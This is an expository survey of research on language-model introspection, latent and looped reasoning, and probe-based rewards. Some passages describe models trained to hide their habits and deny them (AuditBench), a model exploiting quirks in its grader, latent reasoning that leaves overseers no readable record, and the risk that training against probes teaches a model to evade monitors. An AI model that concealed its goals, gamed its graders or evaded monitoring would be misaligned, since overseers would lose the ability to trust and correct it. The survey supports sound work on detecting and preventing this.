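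The workspace study offers a partial explanation of how Claude names injected concepts. Its version of the injection test was easier because the researchers began Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so Claude only had to name it. Claude named the right concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that best copy workspace contents between positions.

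Singh and colleagues accept that a model cannot detect an injection from the prompt alone. But in Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the trial unusual, and a model might detect only that something is unusual. They therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its hidden states. They used open models because they could not test the Claude versions that Lindsey used.

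Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B at first seemed to reproduce Lindsey's result. They detected a fair share of injections and gave very few false alarms. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. This by itself is weak evidence against them, because they could only answer "injection" or "nothing", and neither was correct. In a fairer test that added a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama chose at close to chance level, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed.

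A second line of research provides weaker evidence that models can read their own hidden states. Experimenters sort sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the unprocessed input words did as well as the model or better. When the labels were changed so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label.

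Detecting a disturbance and identifying it also seem to be separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that open models can notice an anomaly and then often make up the concept. Lindsey's results hint at the same separation, since Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought when the injected vector was random, and named things like "mirror" or "Pennsylvania".

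A model may detect a change to its internal states without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model's output denied the injection, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting it. Those signs faded in the last layers, much as the last layers of the chess network Leela discarded winning moves. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Information about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common, so identification was still only rough.

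Some researchers test whether models can predict their own behaviour, without looking at hidden states. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than other models did. One of their experiments suggests that a model may be able to do this without examining its internal states. They trained a small model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. When asked, the model could often say what its first word would be, although it had never trained on questions about itself. It may have just learned to connect each question with a word.

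The evidence strongly supports the ordinary kind of reading, in which later computations use earlier results, and it shows that a prompt can determine which results become widely available. The evidence for self-inspection is much weaker. With the right prompt, some models can sometimes detect that their state is unusual and occasionally identify how. In all of these experiments a person raised the question, and none showed a model examining a hidden state without being asked and using what it found to do better at a task.

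### Models trained to answer questions about hidden states

Researchers can also train a model directly for this kind of reading. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by the question as normal text. The researchers add one recorded hidden state to the oracle's own hidden state at each placeholder, as described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

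According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training for an activation oracle combines three kinds of material: LatentQA, a 2024 set of conversations about hidden states; yes-or-no classification tasks; and a task in which the oracle predicts the words that came before or after the recorded hidden states. The prediction task needs no human labels because the original text supplies the answers. About a million examples were enough, and training a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one high-end processor.

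An oracle's correct answers are hard to interpret. Suppose a model reads that a woman was born in Lyon, and the oracle correctly answers that she was born in France. The model may have inferred the country, or the oracle may have reconstructed the sentence from the model's hidden states and inferred the country from that. The Jacobian lens has less of this problem because it cannot reason, but it can only produce single tokens.

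An oracle is also a separate system, even if it began as a copy. Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, proposes a stricter test for self-knowledge. A model has privileged access to itself only if it explains itself better than a second model could with the same training, computation and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Li reports early results in which models pass this test for some kinds of explanation, especially when there is little training data.

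In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different habits, such as playing down safety problems in cars. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit when asked. When they added the adapter to a new copy, that copy could often describe its habit even if the habit had not been part of the adapter's training.

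One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden bad habits and are trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the habit in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that looks inside the model. Accuracy rose with model size. On habits held back from training, adapters gave correct descriptions 38% of the time for models with 0.6 billion weights and 77% of the time for models with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

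These adapters report what a model tends to do, not what is in its hidden states at a given moment. Their reports are also incomplete. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of quirks in the system that graded it. With the adapter, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned that the behaviours were aimed at getting high scores.

The training depends on outside information, since Shenoy and colleagues could check the descriptions only because they had planted the habits themselves. Li also points out that if a model keeps learning to describe itself, the training may change its behaviour, so that descriptions that were accurate at the start no longer fit and somebody has to produce new ones.

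## Language models that feed their hidden states back in

An ordinary language model can pass a result back to its lower layers only as a token, which discards nearly everything in the hidden state. In Ouro, one of the models described below, the hidden state at each position contains 2,048 numbers, while a token is one choice from a list of 49,152 and so carries less than 16 bits. Two designs feed the hidden state itself back into the model, much as the Sokoban agents did when they ran the same layers three times per move.

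### The two update rules

An ordinary model chooses its next token using the last layer's hidden state, hₙ, at position n. The vector for that token then becomes the next input, xₙ₊₁. Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought) skips the token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), introduced it with the rule

xₙ₊₁ = hₙ

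Each hidden state fed back into the model is called a continuous thought. After a set number of these thoughts, the model goes back to producing words and writes its answer.

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token:

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = M(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾), for t = 1 to T

Here M is the stack of layers, with the same weights in every loop, and T is the number of loops. The model chooses its token from the last state, h⁽ᵀ⁾. Some looped models also take the encoded prompt, e, as input in every loop, so that h⁽ᵗ⁾ = M(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, e).

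Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and sells 5 pencils. How many are left? A model that reasons in writing would produce "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Here is an idealised version of what the other two might do:

| Stage | Coconut | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pass over the question ends in a hidden state that represents 12 | The first loop ends in a hidden state that represents 12 |
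| 2 | That state becomes the input at a new position, and the next pass produces a state that represents 7 | The same layers run again on that state, at the same position, and produce one that represents 7 |
| 3 | The model returns to words and writes "7" | Further loops make "7" more probable, and the model writes it |

In Coconut, the hidden states fed back as inputs stay in the context, where later positions can attend to them. A looped model instead overwrites its state with each loop and repeats all its loops for the next token. Real hidden states don't necessarily contain clear intermediate results.

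### Coconut's training and first results

No data set contains correct hidden states, so Coconut's training starts from written solutions. The model first learns to write every step, then training replaces the first step with one or more thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. In the pencil problem, the middle stage would be a thought followed by "12 − 5 = 7". A thought only has to help the model predict the text that follows, so it doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

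The original experiments used GPT-2, which was already an old and very small model. Coconut scored about 34% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 43% for written reasoning and 17% for answering directly. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through many made-up facts, it scored 97%, compared with 78% for written reasoning. One possible explanation, which *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes, is that a single thought can represent several candidate next steps, while written reasoning has to commit to one that may later turn out to be wrong.

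### Huginn and Ouro

Looped language models reached a useful size in 2025. Geiping and colleagues released Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that they trained with a random number of loops, 32 on average. Later that year, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters.

Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced the number to four because training became unstable. After each loop, a small component called the exit gate gives a probability of stopping. If it gives 0.1 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so a model set to stop once this chance reaches 0.5 would output its token after two loops. The gate is later trained separately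 to continue only when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction.

With four loops, the base models did about as well as ordinary models around three times their size:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
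| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The Qwen3 models had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Ouro used its data efficiently. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. The last stage of Ouro's base training included many worked solutions, which may explain part of its large lead on MATH-500. Running 2.6 billion weights four times takes roughly as much computation per token as running an ordinary model with 10 billion weights, so looping mainly saves memory.

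Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments are more informative. They trained small networks to memorise invented biographies and found that looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per weight, so looping did not help the networks store facts, though it did help them combine what they knew. In another test, the networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, without writing any steps. A three-layer network scored 11% when it ran its layers once and 92% when it ran them four times. A network with twelve different layers, which takes the same computation and has far more weights, scored 35%.

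Ouro also has "Thinking" versions, which the researchers trained on 8.3 million examples of written reasoning and other responses. These models write long solutions and loop before every token, so their scores are not evidence that latent reasoning can replace written reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning and the credit for each loop

Zhu and colleagues then tried rewarding Ouro for correct answers, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. They tried two setups, and neither improved on the Thinking models. In one, the software generating answers always ran four loops, but training calculated the loss at the earlier loop where the gate would have stopped. In the other, generation and training both used four loops, and training ran normally but brought no gain, possibly because small models that had already learned from so many examples had little room to improve.

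Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, offer a different explanation. The usual group-relative method adjusts the probability that the last loop gives to each token. For a token y in an attempt with advantage A, it increases

A · log P⁽ᵀ⁾(y)

where P⁽ᵀ⁾ is the last loop's set of probabilities. The earlier loops do change, but only through their effect on the last one. Since Ouro can produce a full set of probabilities after any loop, the researchers replaced this with

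A · Σ ωₜ log P⁽ᵗ⁾(y)

where the weights ωₜ add up to 1. If a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, the usual method applies all of it to the fourth loop's prediction. With equal weights, the new method applies about 0.43 to each of the four. In the main experiments, the weights came from Ouro's exit gate, but other choices gave similar results. The researchers call the method RLTT, for Reward Latent Thought Trajectories.

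Both methods trained Ouro on the same maths problems for 140 steps, with the same rewards for correct answers. These are the results for the version with 2.6 billion weights:

| Test | Before training | Usual method | RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| BeyondAIME (harder competition maths) | 5.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
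| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 38.4% |

RLTT beat the usual method by an average of 10.9 points across four hard maths tests for this model, and by 5.8 for the smaller one. It also improved performance on GPQA, even though the training included only mathematics.

Much of RLTT's gain probably comes from finishing solutions within the token limit. The models could write at most 3,072 tokens per problem on the hardest maths tests and 2,048 on GPQA. The same Ouro model scored 64.7% on AIME 2024 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which allowed much longer solutions, so its 13.3% here reflects the limit more than its ability. Models trained with RLTT learned to write shorter solutions, though nothing rewarded brevity, while those trained in the usual way often ran out of tokens. RLTT kept its lead on MATH-500 when the limit rose to 4,096 tokens, but a test without a tight limit would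 be more convincing. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so the gain there is 5 problems.

Despite its name, RLTT pushes every loop towards the token that the last loop chose, without checking whether the hidden states are good steps of reasoning. In the pencil problem, it would push the first loop towards "7", even though "12" was the useful intermediate result. AlphaZero's network similarly learns to predict the outcome of its own search. RLTT's lead was especially large when the models could run only one or two loops, which is consistent with early loops learning to predict the last loop's choice.

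An earlier method for Huginn, which Williams and Tureci describe, did judge the intermediate states, by translating each one into text and having GPT-4.1 nano score it. This raised accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.1 points on MathQA, another set of word problems. GPT-4.1 nano supplied extra information from outside, whereas RLTT uses only the answer key.

### Fixed points

If each loop improves the hidden state, a model should be able to solve harder problems by running more loops than it did in training. This depends partly on whether the state settles at a fixed point, which is a state h\* that another loop leaves unchanged, so that M(h\*) = h\*.

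Suppose the state is a single number, and each loop halves it and adds 3, where the 3 stands for the prompt. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, settling towards 6. Starting from 100, it goes to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on, also settling towards 6. If each loop added 3 without halving the state first, the state would keep growing and never settle.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for fixed points in four models by running them for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops all settled quickly. These three read the prompt again in every loop. The smaller Ouro model, which reads it only once, kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer inside the loop reached its own fixed point, so the hidden state repeated the same cycle in every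 loop. In most of the models, each loop also repeated the stages of processing found in a comparable network without loops.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in eight models. The state settled for 98 to 100% of tokens in models that read the prompt again, but for only 10 to 19% in the smaller Ouro base model. The researchers also added random noise to the starting state. Models that read the prompt again answered about as well even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. Ouro produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state, because the noise had destroyed its only copy of the prompt.

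### More loops than in training

A settled model is safe to run for longer, but it gains nothing once it has reached its fixed point. Huginn's ability to predict the next word of a maths problem improved for about 8 to 10 loops and then levelled off. For Ouro, extra loops do harm. Zhu and colleagues ran the larger Thinking model for up to eight loops:

| Loops | OlympiadBench (competition problems) | AIME 2024 |
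|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| 4 (as in training) | 76.4% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 39.3% | 39.0% |

Settling does not guarantee a good answer either. The larger Ouro base model settled for 93 to 96% of tokens by Olszowiec and colleagues' measure, yet its predictions got worse after four loops.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, saw both kinds of failure in tiny networks trained to add four-digit numbers. Depending on where the network rescaled its hidden states, the states either grew until accuracy collapsed or settled at points that gave wrong answers. Their remedy, STARS, varies the number of loops during training and reduces the loss

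0.9 × (prediction error) + 0.1 × ‖Jv‖²

J is the Jacobian of one loop, the same kind of table the Jacobian lens uses. The vector v is an estimate of the direction in which a loop stretches small changes most. If the stretching factor is below 1 near a fixed point, small disturbances die out, as they did in the halving example.

On addition, a network trained with STARS kept 100% accuracy however many loops it ran. On five maths tests, the smaller Ouro model trained with STARS averaged 74.2% with four loops and 65.6% with eight, while ordinary training on the same data gave 70.5% and 53.0%. STARS raised the peak score and roughly halved the drop between four loops and eight.

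The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) are designed to reach a fixed point. An ordinary network produces a hidden state, and a smaller looped network refines it until it almost stops changing. The number of loops varies with the input, but the memory needed for training does not grow with the number of loops. A version with 770 million weights outperformed an ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights trained on twice as many tokens.

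During training, the first network's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until the researchers could remove the refining loops with little loss in performance. This resembles AlphaZero's training, but AlphaZero's improved network made its next search stronger, whereas here the better proposals left less for the refining loops to correct.

### Whether the latent steps do any work

Several studies suggest that some latent steps contribute little. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disturbed Coconut's thoughts and found that this changed answers far less than disturbing written reasoning did. Models trained like Coconut also tended to exploit shortcuts in the test data. *The Weight of Silence* argues from causal tests on chess that Coconut's abilities lie more in its trained weights than in the thoughts it produces. If so, the staged training may improve a model's answers without teaching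 it to use its thoughts as a scratchpad.

Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when the most probable token stopped changing in looped models. In six of their eight models, 76 to 89% of the tokens in the answers were final after the first loop. Later loops mostly made the model more confident in the same token. Harder maths problems did not noticeably increase the number of changes, and Ouro's exit gate would have stopped the model three or four loops later than necessary. In Huginn, by contrast, only a third of the tokens were final after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

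The extra loops may still matter despite these results, because most words in a solution are easy to predict and a few difficult ones can determine whether it succeeds. In the experiments on written reasoning, changing about 4% of a base model's tokens nearly doubled its score. The larger Ouro Thinking model scored only 19% on OlympiadBench when it ran one loop throughout, though part of the drop may come from using it in a way it was not trained for. Olszowiec and colleagues always ran every loop while generating text, so they did not test how early mistakes would affect the words that follow.

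Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) reply more directly in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Their method, LOTUS, gives a model 150 blank positions divided into six blocks, each matched to one step of a written solution. The model processes all the positions together in six loops, and training compares each block with its written step. The same trained model scored 70.0% on GSM8K with six loops, 55.0% with three and 22.7% with one. A model trained without the comparison to written steps scored 63.3%. These results indicate that latent steps can improve a model's answers and that detailed targets help it learn to use them.

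### Latent and written reasoning compared

Fan and colleagues compared several methods on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Two of them, CODI and SIM-CoT, produce thoughts one after another, as Coconut does, but guide them more during training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI also matches some of the model's hidden states to those of a teacher that reasons in words.

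| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Reasoning time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 71.5% | 339 ms |
| LOTUS | 70.0% | 133 ms |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 62.3% | 163 ms |
| CODI | 60.8% | 88 ms |
| No reasoning | 38.3% | none |

The older approach, CODI combined with SIM-CoT, had matched written reasoning almost exactly on GPT-2 but fell behind it as models grew. LOTUS nearly closed the gap and did slightly better than written reasoning on three other sets of maths problems. The written steps in these comparisons were short formulas. When the steps were full sentences instead, LOTUS and written reasoning were equally accurate, at about 68%, and LOTUS was almost seven times as fast.

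*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger speed gain on programming tasks. Its model, LLoCoT, refines 64 hidden states together in two loops before writing any code. LLoCoT averaged 63.6% on four tests, compared with 63.2% for written reasoning, and its reasoning phase was about 42 times faster. Total throughput rose by only 9%, because the model still had to write out the program. A model trained to write the program without any reasoning scored 62.7%, so these tests hardly needed reasoning. More loops did not reliably help here either. A simpler version of LLoCoT had its highest average with three loops and scored lower with four, six or eight.

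These comparisons used small models on fairly easy tasks, so they do not show that latent reasoning can replace thousands of tokens of careful checking on a hard competition problem. Coconut, LOTUS and LLoCoT also learned from written solutions, so they depend on the kind of reasoning they are meant to replace. None of these studies shows a model discovering a better way to reason in its hidden states and using it to improve its next round of training.

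Written reasoning is much easier for people to inspect than continuous thoughts, which have no built-in meaning in words. However, written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which looks for ways to detect misaligned reasoning in models that use continuous thoughts, points out that leaving out the words makes these models efficient but also removes the record that a person could check.

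Some latent states are still partly readable. When Fan and colleagues translated LOTUS's final states into tokens, the correct token from the written solution ranked first 71% of the time. The states also gave some probability to valid alternative steps that were missing from the written solution. They are readable largely because LOTUS trains them to match written steps, whereas Coconut does not train its thoughts this way.

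Another advantage of looped models is that researchers can apply the model's own output layer after each loop to see its current top prediction for the next token. However, this may miss the intermediate results behind that prediction. The Jacobian lens, which found such results in Claude, works less well on looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a study in which it failed at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and stayed reliable for only about two loops in Huginn.

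## Rewards read from a model's internal states

AlphaZero's network has an output that DeepMind trained to estimate who will win. An ordinary language model has no such output, but its hidden states may contain a similar estimate. Researchers can fit a probe to the hidden states to read signals of this kind and use the probe's score as a reward, so that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model doesn't have to notice or describe its own states for this to work.

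### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for an estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed. They needed text with a known point at which success begins, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations of a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule, and every rewrite after that succeeds on the first try.

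Suppose a player who has discovered the dash rule writes "The train was late – nobody minded". Before the dash the attempt has not yet succeeded, and after it the attempt has. The researchers ran Qwen on the first paragraph after each discovery and computed

v = average over conversations of (mean h after success − mean h before success)

where h is the hidden state at one token. They call v the value axis. The value of any other text is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states and v, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

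The axis separated tokens after success from tokens before success with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules not used to build it. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tokens after success always come later in the paragraph, so this result alone can't rule out that the axis partly tracks position.

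The tests outside the game are more informative. Qwen worked on 455 AIME problems, and the researchers then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Value was higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When they asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, value was higher with "no". Value also fell sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach.

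The axis also affects behaviour. Adding v to the hidden states made Qwen backtrack less, predict more often that its solution would succeed, and write shorter code with fewer comments. Subtracting v had the opposite effects.

All of this concerns confidence, which can be misplaced. On 225 programming problems, value was usually higher for a correct solution than for a damaged copy. The difference was large when the researchers shuffled the lines, and fairly large when they replaced the variable names with single letters, which doesn't change what the program does. The difference was smaller for real bugs. A reward based on this axis might therefore favour code that looks tidy over code that works.

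### A preferred word raises the model's confidence

The same study shows that training can easily shift the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "vase" or "keyboard". They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The share of tests in which the preferred word had the highest value rose from 21% to 36.2%, even though nothing in the training referred to value. In ordinary sentences, the preferred word's value rose about 25 times as much as that of other words.

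The researchers then gave 20 of these models programming problems and asked them to use the preferred word when naming functions and variables. The solutions had fewer comments and fewer lines, as they did when the researchers added v. Control words didn't have this effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. One problem was to find when the last of several ants will fall off a plank. The "vase" solution is short, has no comments and is wrong, because it mixes up the ants walking left with those walking right. The researchers counted lines and comments but not how many programs worked, so the study doesn't establish whether the extra confidence usually does harm.

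This is a serious concern for using value as a reward, because value seems to rise for whatever earlier training favoured, whether or not it helps with the task. Rewarding high value could then reinforce behaviour the model had already learned. Other results in the study support this interpretation. Training on GSM8K solutions raised the value of answers to new GSM8K questions but not to MATH-500 questions. After its general post-training, Qwen also had low value on politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, while the base model did not show this pattern. The experiments mainly used one small model, and none of them trained a model with value as the reward.

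### Value and surprise in a few neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou trained probes on a model's hidden state to predict whether it would answer correctly, before it had written anything. They then removed the probes' least important inputs. The probes remained accurate with under 1% of the numbers in the hidden state, and the researchers call these remaining numbers value neurons.

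The predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for a method that used only the length of the question. By the end of a response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

A second set, which the researchers call dopamine neurons, predicts surprise. For each paragraph of a solution they calculated

δ = γV(after) − V(before)

where V is the chance of reaching the correct answer and γ is a discount of at most 1. If a paragraph raises that chance from 30% to 80% and γ is 1, then δ is +0.5. The researchers estimated V by having the model finish the solution several times from each paragraph break and checking the answers.

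A probe trained on δ could then guide a search. The model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and the search kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the candidate was chosen at random and 67.3% when the choice used the model's written estimate of whether each candidate was right. This resembles AlphaZero's use of value estimates, but the search did not change the model's weights, and the probe was trained using known correct answers.

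Xu and colleagues also set the value neurons in a single early layer to zero. This cut one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while removing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Factual recall barely changed in the one layer where they tested it. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that carry unusually large values, and removing those could harm the model for other reasons.

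A probe that can predict success can also supply a reward. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a finding that a simple linear probe predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model, a separate network trained to score answers.

### Rewards for correcting false claims

The interpretability company Goodfire has tested this most fully. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Each round of training works as follows:

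1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question about, for example, medicine, law or history.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes the answer, and the researchers apply two probes to the copy's hidden states. One marks the claims that somebody could check. The other gives each claim a probability of being false.
3. For a sample of the claims with a probability of at least 0.7, the model decides in a separate conversation whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes the text that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
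4. Two more probes on the frozen copy score the attempts. One estimates whether a correction fixes the error, and the other whether a retraction withdraws the right thing.
5. Training compares each attempt with the average for its group, much as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

The original model also checked whether the attempts were legible and relevant, and vague or garbled ones received no reward or a small penalty. Because retractions are easier than corrections, the researchers capped the reward for a retraction at about two thirds of the maximum. They also adjusted the rewards to keep roughly 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

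As the finished system writes an answer, the probes check for doubtful claims. When they detect one, the system adds the model's correction straight after it, usually starting with a phrase like "actually, let me check that", and the model continues from there.

### What produced the 58% reduction

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions. It has three parts:

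- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims even without corrections.
- 35 points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed. The model had fewer mistakes to build on and may have become more cautious.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, after subtracting the errors they introduced.

Only the first part is a change in how the model writes by itself. Applying the paper's formula to its detailed results separates the effect of training from that of monitoring:

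| Set-up | Unresolved false claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes and inserted corrections | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 attempts at each correction | 7.4 | 58% |

Monitoring therefore achieved more than half of the reduction without training. Training added about 26 points when the monitor was running, mostly because the model had become much better at corrections. Best-of-32 sampling added only about one point. In this method, the system takes a majority vote on whether to correct or retract, then picks the attempt with the highest probe score.

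Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before training, so it was not simply saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

The trained model became too willing to back down. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained the claim in 29 to 44% of cases. The trained model almost never did, and the published reward rules gave no reward for maintaining a claim. The probes raised about one false alarm per answer, so this matters to readers, although the 58% figure already counts the resulting errors. In about 3% of answers, a bad early correction disrupted the rest. For example, after wrongly denying that it knew a court case the user had asked about, the model repeatedly discussed the case and then retracted what it had said.

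### What the labels supplied and what they cost

The probes were trained on judgements from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice using web search. The researchers treated a claim as true or false only if both checks agreed. Gemini also graded about 660,000 attempted corrections and retractions. The probes learned to reproduce these judgements from hidden states, so reinforcement learning needed no further searches.

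A probe can only find signals already in the model's hidden states, so it cannot look up a fact the model never learned. Gemini's labels showed which of those signals went with true claims. The signals were a better guide for choosing corrections than the scores Gemma wrote itself. When the original model wrote 256 attempts at each correction, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the errors that the monitor had caught, while choosing by the written scores resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained the model on its written scores, and it hallucinated more.

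Goodfire's shorter account of the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests three reasons a model might not use information it already represents. It may not reliably identify when a task calls for accurate recall, since it also writes fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent and confident answers. Or the parts that check a fact may be only weakly connected to the parts that produce the next word. The first explanation resembles Gwern's account of the small model that could already translate but did not reliably identify the task.

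The probes made the training much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for 300 steps would have cost $344,064, while the probe rewards cost about $3,818. The probe figure leaves out the original labelling, which would have cost very roughly $60,000 at the same price of $35 per thousand searches, assuming one search fee per request. The saving is still large, and later runs can reuse the same probes. Some tasks need far fewer labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward probe that used 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43.

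Training a copy of Gemma to imitate the probes' corrections and retractions directly did not work as well. In a single run, this produced a 39% reduction with the monitor and no reduction without it.

Gemini also graded the final results, using the same instructions and tools that had produced the labels. If Gemini makes systematic mistakes, the model could have learned to exploit them, and the evaluation would miss it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

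### Whether a model can satisfy the probe without improving

Many safety researchers are wary of training on probes. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual fear that a model penalised for bad thoughts will learn to have them where the detector can't find them. The model would then look better but be harder to monitor. Past results depend heavily on the method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work in which training with lie detectors led to real honesty in some setups and evasion in others.

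A little calculus shows why the method matters. Suppose a probe gives a bad-behaviour score s(z) to a hidden state z, and training tries to lower the average score. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, has two parts:

∇E[s] = E[s(z) · ∇log π(text)] + E[∇s(z)]

Here π(text) is the probability that the model writes a text. The first part makes texts with high scores less likely. The second lowers the score of the same text by changing the hidden states behind it. A model that writes a false date could keep writing it while its hidden states change so that the probe no longer flags it.

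Using a frozen copy removes the second part, because the copy's hidden states don't change during training. The same text always gets the same score, so the model can improve its reward only by writing different text. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents the frozen copy as the company's answer to the critics, and also proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another.

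Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire, compared the two approaches. In one experiment they trained language models to stop helping with harmful requests, with a score from the hidden states as the whole reward. These are their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Measure | Before training | Gradient through the probe | Reward from a frozen copy |
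|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Safe questions answered | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

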